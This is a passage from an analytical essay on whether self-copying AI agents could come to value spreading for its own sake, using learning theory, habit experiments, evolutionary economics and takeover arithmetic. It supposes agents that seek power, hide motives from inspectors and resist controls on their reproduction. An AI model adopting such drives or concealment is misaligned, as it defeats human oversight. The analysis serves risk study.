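The value of a machine falls more slowly because it is one step further from the reward. An observer who stopped watching after 22 rounds might see the agent still seeking machines and conclude that it wanted them for their own sake. By 50 rounds, that value has almost disappeared. A stored value of this kind is therefore an out-of-date prediction, not yet a terminal goal, and it lasts only if the agent does not test it.

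It might go untested for a long time. If the developers stop the agent's learning, *α* becomes 0 and the value stays where it was. Copying can have a similar effect. If every new copy starts from a file saved before the catalogue closed, it starts with the full value of 1, and a copy that runs for only five rounds will still have 59% of that value when it shuts down. Its replacement starts again at 1. A lineage could continue like this indefinitely, even though no member's motive would survive a longer life.

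Now suppose the agent also gets a hidden reward of 0.2 from the installation itself, as the miser gets pleasure from owning money. When the catalogue closes, the value of an installed copy falls towards 0.2 and stays there, however many fruitless rounds follow. This agent would keep copying as long as the penalty for copying was less than 0.2, so it comes much closer to having a terminal drive to spread.

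### Rats and people when the reward loses its value

An agent that uses only this rule has to fail repeatedly to get the reward before it learns that the reward has gone. Animals can sometimes do better. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind regardless of whether they pressed. They then taught one group an aversion to the lever food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again without giving them any food.

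The rats that had come to dislike the lever's food pressed the lever less than the controls did. The lever had delivered none of that food since then, so pressing it could not have taught them to press less. They must have connected pressing with that particular food and pressed less because they no longer wanted it. At this stage, the rats pressed the lever only as a means of getting the food.

The following year Adams varied the amount of training, as Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) recount in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after Adams devalued the food, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses kept pressing as much as those whose food had not been devalued.

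Psychologists usually describe the overtrained rats as having a habit, meaning that the surroundings trigger the act without any thought of its result. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, notes that such a rat would reject the food if someone offered it, and that habits weaken when the animal moves to a different place, whereas a miser would still look for money in a new town. So although the overtrained rat looks like a miser, it is closer to Mill's account of habit than to his account of money, and evidence for habits gives little support to the idea that an animal can come to want the means itself.

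Training does not always produce even a habit. In one set of experiments by Bouton's group, rats could earn food by pressing a lever only while a tone was sounding. After 66 sessions and more than a thousand rewarded presses, they still pressed less once the food made them ill, so the pressing had not become a habit. Food had come during only about half of the tones, and when the group delivered it during every tone, a habit formed. Bouton proposes that animals stop attending to what they are doing when the reward is fully predictable. Dickinson had suggested that practice matters because a well-trained animal no longer notices that how much it does something affects what it gets.

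Having a choice also seems to keep behaviour sensitive to the value of its results. Klossek and colleagues taught 42 children aged three and four to touch butterflies on a screen to play clips from two cartoons, then showed them one cartoon until they were bored with it. Children who had learned with both butterflies on the screen preferred the butterfly that played the other cartoon. Those who had learned with one butterfly at a time had no such preference, although they had watched about as many clips. By analogy, an agent that constantly chose between making a copy and doing the work itself would be less likely to copy out of habit than one that began every job by making copies.

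Researchers have had great difficulty producing habits in adults by repetition. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In the first, 74 students learned to respond to signals by pressing foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses on that side fell by an average of 74%, compared with 2% on the other, and longer training made no significant difference to the gap. In the last experiment, people pressed keys for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough. Those trained for three days had made about 11,400 presses on average, compared with 2,100 for those trained for one day, but both groups were equally ready to stop working for the snack they were tired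 of.

These failures do not prove that human habits are rare. de Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, far longer than any of the experiments lasted. But later attempts have also failed. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) used a different test, in which pressing a key stopped making the reward more likely, and people were again as flexible after three days of training as after less. The animal results are firmer, though *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) points out that they do not always replicate either.

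A 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found that longer training made people less sensitive to a snack losing its value. Two groups later repeated the experiment and found no effect of training. Most of their participants kept working for the unwanted snack even after a single day of training, so the groups concluded that habits had formed very fast. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected a hidden reward. The participants knew they wouldn't have to eat the snacks they earned, so they could have been saving them for later, or they could have been pressing the button out of boredom.

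To check, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and told 107 students that one of the two outcomes would now cost them money. This time only 36 fell into the group that changed its behaviour least, and this group rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the others did. In a reanalysis of the two earlier experiments, people who still liked the snack were more likely to keep working for it. The correlation in the new experiment was modest, at 0.32, so liking doesn't explain all the persistence. Still, the results are good evidence that behaviour which seems to have lost its purpose often still has one, because the experimenter failed to remove it.

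These experiments were too short to test Allport's example of the sailor, whose love of the sea grew over years. But they make it unlikely that a few days of repetition can detach an act from its purpose in a creature that can think about what the act is for.

### Organisations that outlast their purpose

Organisations provide better-documented examples of a means becoming an end. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that the German Social Democratic Party had built up an organisation in order to transform society, but that keeping the organisation going had then become an end. He thought the party had grown cautious because bold action would put its members, funds and salaried posts at risk.

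Robert Merton described something similar on a smaller scale in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), which he called the displacement of goals. Officials learn to follow rules because the rules usually serve the organisation's purpose, and some keep following them even when doing so defeats that purpose. This is close to Mill's account of habit, since the officials have acquired a way of working.

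The American charity now called the March of Dimes comes close to a natural severed-link test. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938, as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. In 1955 a large trial showed that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which the foundation had funded, worked. Instead of closing once polio was under control, the foundation announced a broader mission in 1958, and birth defects became its main concern.

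Someone who cared only about children's health would have wanted to keep the foundation's national network of volunteers and fundraisers, because it was useful against other diseases too. Keeping it therefore doesn't show that the foundation had come to exist for its own sake.

Reasoning from organisations to minds is also difficult because an organisation can go on recruiting after its purpose has gone, even if all its members treat the organisation as a means. The staff want their salaries, the volunteers enjoy each other's company, and the director likes being a director. If the people who cared most about the original cause leave once it succeeds, those who remain will care more about the organisation on average, even though nobody has changed their mind. In the Price equation, this change counts as selection, not learning. Goal displacement in an organisation is therefore not in itself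 evidence that a means has become an end for anyone in it.

### Intrinsification in an agent that copies itself

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) treat intrinsification as one possible cause of goal drift in AI, where an agent departs over time from the goal that people gave it. They say that this is the most speculative part of their overview.

Hendrycks and colleagues, like Mill, start their argument from money. Buying something one wants produces a reward signal in the brain. Having money usually goes along with this, so the brain connects the two, until getting money can set off the signal even if the person buys nothing. AI models trained by reinforcement learning also repeat what earns them reward. If some condition regularly accompanies success, a model might come to seek that condition for its own sake. Their example is an agent that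 repeatedly gets more reward when it has more power. It might begin to want power in general, including kinds that are no use for its tasks.

As evidence about people, they cite experiments in which receiving money activated the reward system in adults' brains much as pleasant tastes and smells do. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because in the learning rule above the prediction error is positive whenever an agent unexpectedly reaches a situation with a high stored value, even if *r* is zero. Money should therefore produce something like a reward signal even in people who want it only for what it buys. To show that money had become an end, an experimenter would have to make it worthless and see whether the signal persisted.

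The argument applies to copying only if reward regularly follows copying and reaches the agent that made the copy. People who earn money usually get to spend it themselves, but a catalogue agent's copy works on another machine, so the reward for its work may not reach the parent. If the institute rewards each agent only for its own entries, the parent gains nothing from making a copy, and copying never acquires value for it. If the institute scores the whole team together, every useful copy raises the parent's reward, and the value of copying can build up as in the table.

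Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that goals can drift in this way only if agents also keep learning after training. They expect that agents will, because people want systems that improve with use. An agent whose weights no longer change could still write a note in its memory file, such as "get more machines before starting anything". That note would stay until someone edited it, rather than losing a tenth of its force each time it failed.

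However, an agent that has learned to value copies of itself will unlearn this by the same process if it keeps learning after copies stop bringing any reward. Intrinsification is therefore most plausible where an agent learns while copying is rewarded and then stops learning, or where copying itself has begun to bring a reward that nobody intended.

What the agent learns also depends on how varied its experience is. An agent that had sometimes made copies when there were no archives left to read could learn that copies are valuable only when there is work for them to do. If every copy it made had been useful, it would have had no chance to learn this. It might then treat copies as valuable in every situation, much as people who have always been able to spend their money may never ask what they would want it for if they couldn't. Developers could reduce this risk by including training cases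 where copying is possible but pointless.

Winning others over may be more prone to intrinsification than copying is, because the reward comes sooner and it is clearer who earned it. When a catalogue agent persuades the agent at a university's sound archive to help, the recordings may arrive within the hour, and they go to the agent that did the persuading. A copy may take weeks to finish its first archive, and by then its parent has done many other things that could equally have caused the success.

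## Whether natural selection produces a desire for descendants

Learning can turn a means into an end within one agent's lifetime, whereas selection works on populations over many lifetimes. Animals are the best evidence of what selection does to motives, because it has acted on their ancestors for billions of years, favouring whatever left more descendants. Animals want food, sex, safety and status rather than wanting descendants above all else, which suggests that selection doesn't reliably produce a terminal drive to spread. Most animals presumably don't know that sex leads to offspring, and many people, who do know, use contraception.

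In evolutionary terms, food is only a means to having descendants, but a hungry animal wants it for its own sake. Selection has turned many such means into ends, yet it has mostly not produced a desire for descendants themselves. Economists who study the evolution of preferences have an explanation for this pattern, which also implies that the pattern might not hold for every kind of agent.

### Two births and thousands of meals

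An animal that wanted only offspring would have to learn which of its actions lead to offspring. Robson (2001) argued in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that such an animal would see too few births to learn this reliably.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An individual that tries each option once and sticks with the better one, tossing a coin if they tie, ends up with B a third of the time. It averages 1.56 offspring, while an individual with an inborn preference for A averages 1.67. If that difference lasted for 20 generations, a lineage with the preference would grow to about four times the size of a lineage without it.

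More trials would solve the problem, but an animal has far fewer births than meals. Suppose the same odds decide whether an animal leaves a feeding ground with a full stomach. After 50 meals at each of two grounds, its chance of picking the worse one is below one in a thousand. A person who eats three times a day could finish that comparison in about five weeks, and may eat 40,000 meals in a life that includes two births. An animal that likes being full can therefore learn where to feed. It could never learn from its own life that being full leads to more offspring, but it doesn't need to, because animals that liked being full were more likely to become its ancestors.

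In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) describe this as a combination of two kinds of information. Some facts, such as that fatty food is a good source of energy, stay true for thousands of generations, so selection can produce desires based on them. Others, such as where the food is this week, change too fast, so the animal has to learn them itself. Robson compares this to the chess computer Deep Blue, which could not search to the end of a game and so gave each position a score based partly on the pieces left. The pieces matter only because they help to win, but a program that searches only a few moves ahead plays better if it treats them as valuable.

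Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on the scarcity of births. In their model, an animal decides whether to accept an option, such as a piece of food. Let Δ be the difference that accepting really makes to its chance of reproducing, and δ the animal's own estimate of that difference. The animal may also simply like accepting, by an amount *y*, and it accepts whenever *y* + δ is above zero. Samuelson and Swinkels proved that the most successful animals have the *y* for which

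$$E[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

Whenever the animal is exactly undecided, accepting should on average make no difference to its success. If its estimates are already right at that point, the best *y* is zero. The animal then eats only because it understands how eating affects its chances of reproducing.

One example shows how much a liking for food can help an animal succeed. The animal knows its exact chance of success if it eats, which may be anything from 0 to 1. If it doesn't eat, its chance is always 1/3, but its impression of that chance is pure noise. When the two options seem equally good to the animal, eating is better by 1/6 on average, and the best liking for food is 1/3. The animal succeeds 50% of the time with no liking for food and 52.5% of the time with the best liking. With perfect knowledge it would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the liking makes up a little under half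 of what the animal loses through ignorance.

Selection should therefore make animals value an act for itself only where they don't understand what it leads to. An animal that likes sex, and knows which behaviour leads to it, doesn't need a separate liking for courtship. Tastes are also much easier to evolve than knowledge. A small mutation can make carrots taste slightly better, but a brain born knowing about vitamin A would require many changes at once. Experience can't always supply the missing knowledge either, since several generations of plenty don't rule out a famine next year.

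In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen objects that Robson's scenarios ignore useful ideas from other evolutionary research. Perhaps animals follow many special-purpose rules and rarely weigh one good against another. That would change the account of how desires work, but the rules would still respond to food and mates rather than to numbers of descendants.

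### Planning came after wanting

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a historical reason why humans did not evolve a single desire for offspring. Brains that learn from rewards existed for millions of years before any brain could plan far ahead. Their rewards had to come soon after the act, so fatty food tasted good at once, although it helped an animal to breed only months later. When human ancestors became able to reason about distant consequences, they used this ability to get the food and sex they already wanted. That took a much smaller change than replacing all the old rewards with one desire for offspring and knowledge of how to have them.

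Yudkowsky accepts that a creature could desire only descendants. It would eat without feeling hunger, because it would know that it had to eat to reproduce. It would explore without being curious if it knew that exploring had helped its ancestors reproduce. But it would need a good theory of what leads to descendants, and nobody had even thought of natural selection until less than two centuries ago.

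If ignorance were the only reason for wanting food and sex, selection should begin to replace those desires once a species overcame its ignorance. If Yudkowsky is right about the history, they could last far longer, because there may be no series of small improvements that leads from a thousand desires to a single desire for descendants. He allows that another billion years of selection might produce that desire.

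### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested the idea on simulated learning agents. They separated fitness, which only the experimenters counted, from reward, which the agents learned to seek. They then tried thousands of reward schemes, including some that rewarded only the events that counted towards fitness, and recorded how much fitness the agents achieved under each.

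In one experiment, the agent moved around a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose on every step when it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of 3,240 reward schemes, all that beat the best fitness-only scheme penalized thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because agents that found water too rewarding did not eat often enough.

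Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) describe another experiment more fully in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The grid now held two boxes, whose positions varied between environments but stayed fixed throughout an agent's life. Food was inside closed boxes. After opening a box, the agent had one step to eat the food before it escaped, and each open box had a 10% chance of closing on every step. Each meal added one to fitness. In one condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and could always find food in closed boxes. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes were empty for the first half.

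The researchers compared 54,000 reward schemes in each condition. The best ones gave the most reward for eating, but they also scored the step when a box opened higher than most other steps on which the agent was hungry. Where food was always available, that step brought a reward of up to 0.2, while most other hungry steps brought a small penalty. Where food came late, it brought a penalty of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05. This smaller penalty was enough to make agents run back and forth opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps, so they already knew the route when the food arrived. Agents rewarded only for eating had to learn the route once the food was there.

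On the severed-link test, the agents that opened empty boxes would count as wanting to open boxes for its own sake. The reward for opening boxes was part of their design, so it did not fade when no food came, whereas a learned value would have faded. Under a few reward schemes, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat. For them the means had displaced the end, much as spreading displaced the catalogue by generation 50. The search rejected those schemes because the neglected end was fitness itself. It would not have protected an end that did not affect fitness.

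The third experiment produced the largest difference. The agent looked for worms at the ends of three corridors and could not see a worm until reaching it. Whenever the agent ate one, another appeared in a different corridor.

| What the agent got reward for | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps, on average |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating | 1.1 |
| Eating, plus a much larger weight on actions it had not taken recently | 408.7 |

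The agent rewarded only for eating did worse than chance because it misjudged where the worms were and got stuck. The larger weight on unfamiliar actions kept the third agent moving.

These results follow partly from how the search was set up. It included the fitness-only schemes, so the best scheme could not do worse than those, and only the size of the gap was in doubt. The researchers also selected the schemes themselves, and counted meals instead of offspring. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, came closer to biology. Their agents had to keep up their energy to live longer and have more children, and each child inherited its parent's reward function with mutations. Positive rewards for food evolved without anyone choosing which rewards to keep.

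Singh and colleagues also describe when a reward for fitness alone would be enough. The agent would need a long life in an unchanging world, and senses and learning methods good enough to find the best behaviour eventually. This resembles the condition Samuelson and Swinkels found, since in both cases the agent would misunderstand little about its world.

### Agents that estimate their own fitness

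van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, argued that organisms do have something like fitness as their ultimate goal. On this theory, each organism contains an estimate of its own fitness, spread through its body instead of stored in one place. When the estimate is high, the organism changes little. When it is low, the organism varies its behaviour, or its descendants' genes, more widely, since staying the same would probably lead to extinction. Cells are known to mutate faster under stress. In *Active causation and the origin of meaning*, van Hateren (2013) had simulated 100 contests between populations that adjusted their mutation rates in this way and populations with fixed rates. The adjustable populations gradually drove their rivals extinct.

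The simulation shows that an estimate of fitness can be useful, but it doesn't show that anything with such an estimate wants descendants. The simulated organisms could estimate their fitness almost perfectly, whereas van Hateren accepts that real organisms must rely on rules of thumb. An estimate made up of hunger, fear and tiredness would make an animal behave much as if it had separate desires for food, safety and rest.

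Van Hateren also considered robots that reproduce by themselves and have some unrelated goal, such as moving fast. Unless something isolates that goal from the rest of the robot's development, he expects it to turn "gradually, but inevitably" into the goal of reproducing. He thinks this would happen sooner in more intelligent robots, because they keep revising their lesser goals. People could prevent it by controlling the robots' reproduction, as farmers do with livestock, though he expects intelligent robots to resist.

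This is very close to the claim about the catalogue agents, but van Hateren did not simulate it. Intelligence could also have the opposite effect. A clever catalogue agent may change its plans every hour, but the better it understands its situation, the more reason it has to keep its ultimate goal unchanged. Omohundro and Bostrom expect it to preserve that goal.

### Hanson's prediction

Animals want many different things partly because they understand little. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Robin Hanson predicted that our descendants, once they have evolved enough to understand more, will probably know, directly and in the abstract, that they simply value having more descendants. He applied this prediction to both biological and artificial descendants, and called it one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knew.

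Hanson assumes that selection will continue long enough to produce a desire for descendants, though he gives no date. In people, this could take a very long time. Software can pass through many generations in a day, but perfect copying creates no new variation for selection to act on, so speed alone does not guarantee that the desire will appear.

Hanson also assumes that environments will be diverse and changing. His argument depends heavily on this, because he grants that evolved values only have to produce the same behaviour as a desire for descendants in the environments where selection happened. In a stable world, hunger and lust can produce that behaviour. Once people invent contraception, lust leads to fewer births, and someone who wanted descendants would adjust when others did not.

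Yet changing environments can also favour built-in rewards. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, suggest that searching for alternative rewards might be particularly useful when environments are varied, when they change over time, or when lifetimes are short. The two views are compatible if which reward is better depends on how much the agent understands. An agent that can work out what leads to descendants in a new environment would benefit from wanting them directly, while one that cannot would do better with a liking for something that usually helps produce them.

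Another premise is that a simple, abstract goal works better than a mess of desires. "More descendants" is simple to state, but acting on it requires forecasting the effects of each choice over many generations. A creature could want only descendants and still use rules of thumb, much as a chess player who wants to win counts pieces.

The goal can also be defined in more than one way. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes three rewards for training artificial agents, all weighted by genetic similarity. The first counts each related genotype once, as long as it has a living carrier. The second adds a point for every birth and subtracts one for every death, and the third counts every relative alive at the time. An agent with the first reward has little reason to make a second copy except as insurance, while an agent with either of the others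 would keep making copies.

Attitudes to risk are another complication. In *Evolved Desires*, a separate post, Hanson argued that selection favours great caution about risks that strike a whole lineage at once. Carl Shulman disagreed. He thought a lineage with a 1% chance of taking over all the Solar System's resources should value that chance as much as a certain 1% share.

More importantly, Hanson compares an abstract desire for descendants with a jumble of habits, not with another abstract, long-term goal. A catalogue agent could reason just as clearly about how to leave more copies of itself, as a means of serving the catalogue. Hanson would need to show that also caring about the catalogue puts the agent at a competitive disadvantage.

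Finally, he assumes that no authority halts the process. He sees no way out except to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and it would work only until the civilisation met aliens. He also fears that such a civilisation would slowly rot. He does not think weaker controls would help. If a government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who won its approval, and they would seek approval as a way of having more descendants.

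That last step does not necessarily follow. If the institute could inspect its agents' motives, and refused machines to any that wanted to copy themselves as an end in itself, that desire would reduce an agent's fitness. Selection would continue, but it would favour agents that either lacked the desire or hid it well, depending on how good the inspections were.

Later the same day, Hanson conceded that there may be many possible equilibria, and that in some of them whatever maximises reproduction might also maximise some other set of values. The hosts that lend machines only to accurate catalogue agents would create such an equilibrium. While it lasted, selection would not favour agents that wanted copies over agents that wanted a good catalogue. Hanson doubted that people could maintain such conditions for long, and he may be right, but his prediction then depends on how stable those conditions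 are.

### Strategies and utility functions

Wei Dai, commenting on *Evolved Desires*, raised the more basic objection that selection acts on behavior, not utility functions. Successful creatures would be cautious about risks that strike everyone at once and bold about risks that each runs separately, like the catalogue agents choosing between shared and separate hosts.

Dai thought that describing this mixture as a single utility function stretched the idea too far, and preferred to say that selection had favoured a strategy. Hanson answered that any risk can be split into a shared part and a separate part, and that a creature's preferences can treat the two differently.

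Hanson's answer shows that preferences can describe the behaviour, but not that a desire for descendants produces it. A creature could follow the same strategy because it fears disasters that hit everyone, because a parent taught it to, or because it wants to keep a catalogue going. Selection does not favour one of these motives over another as long as they lead to the same choices, and Hanson describes what evolves as "roughly behaviorally-equivalent".

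### Human fertility after contraception

Humans provide a partial test of whether selection produces a desire for descendants. Contraception cut the link between sex and births, but the desire for sex remained. Fertility fell as incomes rose, which Rayo and Robson take as striking evidence that people value things other than offspring. But if a desire for children now explains more of the variation in how many children people have than the desire for sex does, selection could be making the desire for children stronger.

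This requires the differences to be partly heritable, and they are. *Behavior Genetic Modeling of Human Fertility* (Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues, 2001) found that among Danish twins born in the 1950s, genes had a moderate influence on the number of children and a stronger one on the age at which people first tried to have a child. Since trying for a child is a deliberate act, this suggests that genes affect intentions as well as the ability to conceive. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf and colleagues, 2015) found that common genetic variants, measured directly in British and Dutch women, accounted for about 10% of the variation in number of children and 15% in age at first birth.

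The first term of the Price equation gives a rough estimate of how fast selection could raise fertility. Suppose people average 1.6 children, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and 10% of the variance is heritable. Selection would then raise the average by 0.1 × 1.3² / 1.6, or about 0.11 children per generation. If nothing else changed, the average would reach two children in about four generations. With a heritability of 30%, it would take less than two generations.

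United Nations forecasts assumed that fertility in rich countries would settle near a constant level. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019), Jason Collins and Lionel Page projected world population on the assumption that children partly inherit their parents' fertility. In their projection, children from large families made up a growing share of each generation, so fertility rose again and the world's population grew larger than the United Nations expected.

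Other researchers doubt that heritability will have so much effect. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled family size as part of a lifestyle that people learn from their parents and from others. Fertility rose over time in their model too, but it could stay low if new lifestyles kept appearing quickly enough. Arenberg and colleagues argued in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022) that a population won't necessarily grow in the long term just because parents pass on high fertility to some of their children. If couples in a religious community have four children each, but only 45% of those children stay and live as their parents did, each couple leaves 1.8 successors and the community shrinks.

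Culture has also changed much faster than selection could act. South Korean women had about six children each in 1960 and fewer than one by 2018. A gain of 0.11 children per generation would be hard to notice against a fall of five in two generations.

Selection could raise fertility without making people want children more. Genes that made people impulsive, careless about contraception, or more likely to stay in a religion that encourages large families would also spread. The Danish finding about first attempts is some evidence for a change in motives, but people also try for a child to please a partner or their parents.

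Wanting children also differs from wanting descendants. People who want children usually want to raise them, and adoption can satisfy that desire completely. Few men try to become sperm donors, although it would give them many genetic offspring for very little effort. Singh and colleagues place childhood play and sex on one scale, where sex is more directly connected to reproductive success but still only predicts it. A desire to raise children is further along that scale. If selection is now strengthening this desire, people are acquiring a better-targeted intermediate desire, and Hanson's prediction is still some way from coming true.

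### An agent that understands selection

Built-in desires become less useful as agents get better at planning. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, returned to the corridors and worms, but let the agent see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that could plan only part of the way to the worm often ate far more if it was rewarded for actions it had not taken recently as well as for eating. Once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, the length of the longest route to a meal, rewarding only eating worked as well as any other reward.

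By the same reasoning, a catalogue agent that understood how lineages grow would not need to like machines, hosts or copies, because it could work out when each was useful. Samuelson and Swinkels show that a fully informed agent leaves the most descendants if it values only descendants. But their model compares this agent only with agents that value descendants and also value things like food for their own sake. It does not include an agent that pursues descendants as a means to something else.

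Understanding natural selection does not make people want what it favours. People have known about it since the nineteenth century, and few have responded by trying to have as many descendants as possible. Yudkowsky's reaction was that doing so would be no fun.

A catalogue agent could use the same knowledge to protect its catalogue. Lineages with few copies tend to disappear, and if its own lineage did, there might be nobody to look after the catalogue. It therefore has a reason to make copies as diligently as an agent that wants them for their own sake. Unlike that agent, it would stop once another copy could do nothing more for the catalogue.

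## Whether agents that spread for its own sake outcompete agents that spread for a purpose

In this section, a purposeful agent is one that spreads only to serve its original goal, such as compiling a catalogue, and a rival is one that spreads for its own sake and has no other goal. Selection cannot favour the rival while the two behave alike, so the outcome depends on where their behaviour differs and how much each difference reduces the number of copies.

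### Where their behaviour differs

The most obvious difference is that purposeful agents spend time on the original goal. A machine that spends an hour checking catalogue entries cannot spend that hour looking for another machine. If purposeful agents give half their machine time to the catalogue and rivals give none, the rivals might leave twice as many copies. But work on the catalogue is a disadvantage only if it doesn't help the agents get machines. Where hosts lend machines in return for entries, purposeful agents fall behind only by doing more than the hosts require.

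Purposeful agents also have to work out that copies would help, whereas agents that spread for its own sake want copies from the start. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, saw something similar in human organisations: those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others find it much harder to expand as a means without compromising their values. He expected this difference to vanish in agents that plan well over long periods, and thought selection should not discriminate between such agents' values. A commenter doubted that people could make such planners efficient enough to survive against other designs. A catalogue agent could do the reasoning once and write the conclusion in its memory file. Its copies would then save time, but they would be following a rule without checking the reasons for it.

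Both kinds of agent can misjudge how to get a machine, but only a purposeful agent can misjudge whether the machine is worth having. The more useful it thinks copies are, the more of them it leaves, so selection could make purposeful agents too optimistic about copies without changing what they want. An agent convinced that the catalogue always needs another reader would make as many copies as a rival that spreads for its own sake.

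Caution, however, puts agents that spread for a purpose at a disadvantage. *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a critique of Christiano's argument, points out that people who care about the distant future have more reason to hesitate before doing anything drastic, because they worry more about disasters and about whether their own values are right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), adds that some agents will refuse to lie or steal, and that some will devote more resources than others to making sure their successors share their values. A catalogue agent might turn down a machine because the owner wanted it to wipe a shelf of recordings first, while a rival that spreads for its own sake would accept.

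Finally, purposeful agents stop spreading when another copy would add nothing to the catalogue. This could matter more than everything else. If a million purposeful agents stop while a single rival keeps doubling, the rival's lineage catches up in 20 doublings, provided there are enough free machines. If the purposeful agents already hold all the machines and can keep them, stopping does not put them at a disadvantage.

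Agents that spread for its own sake may have disadvantages too. Two agents that each want copies of *themselves* will compete for the same machine, whereas two catalogue agents would be content for either to have it. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) expected an intense race to colonise space to favour groups that cooperate closely, since their members avoid aiming for the same star and help each other keep outsiders away. A shared goal might give a purposeful lineage a similar advantage, unless its rivals wanted copies of their whole kind and cooperated just as well.

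### How long a takeover would take

Let *c* now stand for the fraction by which purposeful agents fall short of rivals in each generation, and no longer for the cost of running a copy. If a rival leaves ten copies and *c* = 0.1, a purposeful agent leaves nine. Let *ρ* be the number of rivals for each purposeful agent. After *t* generations,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\rho_0}{(1-c)^t}$$

If rivals start at one in a million, they draw level when *ρ* reaches 1, which takes

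$$t = \frac{\ln(10^6)}{-\ln(1-c)} \approx \frac{13.8}{c}$$

generations. The approximation on the right holds when *c* is small.

| Shortfall *c* | Generations until rivals draw level | Time at one generation a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | Under three weeks |
| 0.1 | 131 | About four months |
| 0.001 | 13,800 | 38 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 million | 38,000 years |
| 10⁻¹² | 14 trillion | 38 billion years |

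For software that copies itself daily, a 10% disadvantage would be decisive within months, while a disadvantage of one part in a trillion would take nearly three times the present age of the universe to become decisive. The argument therefore depends mostly on the size of the disadvantage, *c*.

The takeover would also be hard to notice early. With *c* = 0.1, rivals would make up less than 1% of the population at generation 87 but more than 99% by generation 175.

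*Should we expect the future to be good?* applies similar arithmetic to groups of people with different values. In one example, people with good long-term values start at 1% of the population and spread 50% faster than the short-sighted majority. Fanatics start at 0.2% but spread 80% faster than the majority. The first group grows to just over 20% of the population, then shrinks as the fanatics overtake it. Catalogue agents could rise and fall in the same way. They might first displace agents that rarely copy themselves, and an observer at that stage would have no reason to suspect that something else was growing faster.

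These calculations assume that *c* stays constant, that the two kinds of agent do not interact, and that every copy inherits its parent's motive exactly.

If *c* varies, the outcome depends on the total disadvantage over all generations. Suppose *c* starts at 0.1 and halves every generation, perhaps because purposeful agents are learning to copy themselves more efficiently. The ratio of rivals to purposeful agents would then level off at about 23% above its starting value. Growth also changes the contest. Bostrom (2004) notes in *The Future of Human Evolution* that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains resources only in proportion to a power of time, while a population of copies can grow exponentially. Free machines therefore run out, and agents can then multiply only by taking machines from one another. An agent that was slow to claim empty machines might be good at defending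 occupied ones.

Chance also matters while rivals are few. In the usual textbook model of a population of constant size, a single rival with a 0.1% advantage has only about a 0.2% chance of founding a lasting lineage. But if one in a million agents were such a rival, a population of a billion would include a thousand of them, and the chance that at least one founded a lasting lineage would be about 86%.

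Interaction between the two kinds of agent could matter much more than a small difference in growth. Suppose purposeful agents can recognise rivals and shut down a fraction *d* of them in each generation. Rivals then gain ground only if *d* is smaller than *c*, the fraction of growth that purposeful agents give up to pursue their purpose. If *c* is 0.001, shutting down slightly more than one rival in a thousand per generation is enough to stop rivals gaining ground, provided that the policing itself takes few resources. Attacks on purposeful agents would help rivals in the same way, and rivals might attack more readily.

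If purposeful agents occasionally produce rivals through copying errors, the rivals don't all have to descend from a small initial group. When *c* is one in a trillion, an error in one of every billion copies would change the population far faster than selection could.

### Shulman's two civilisations

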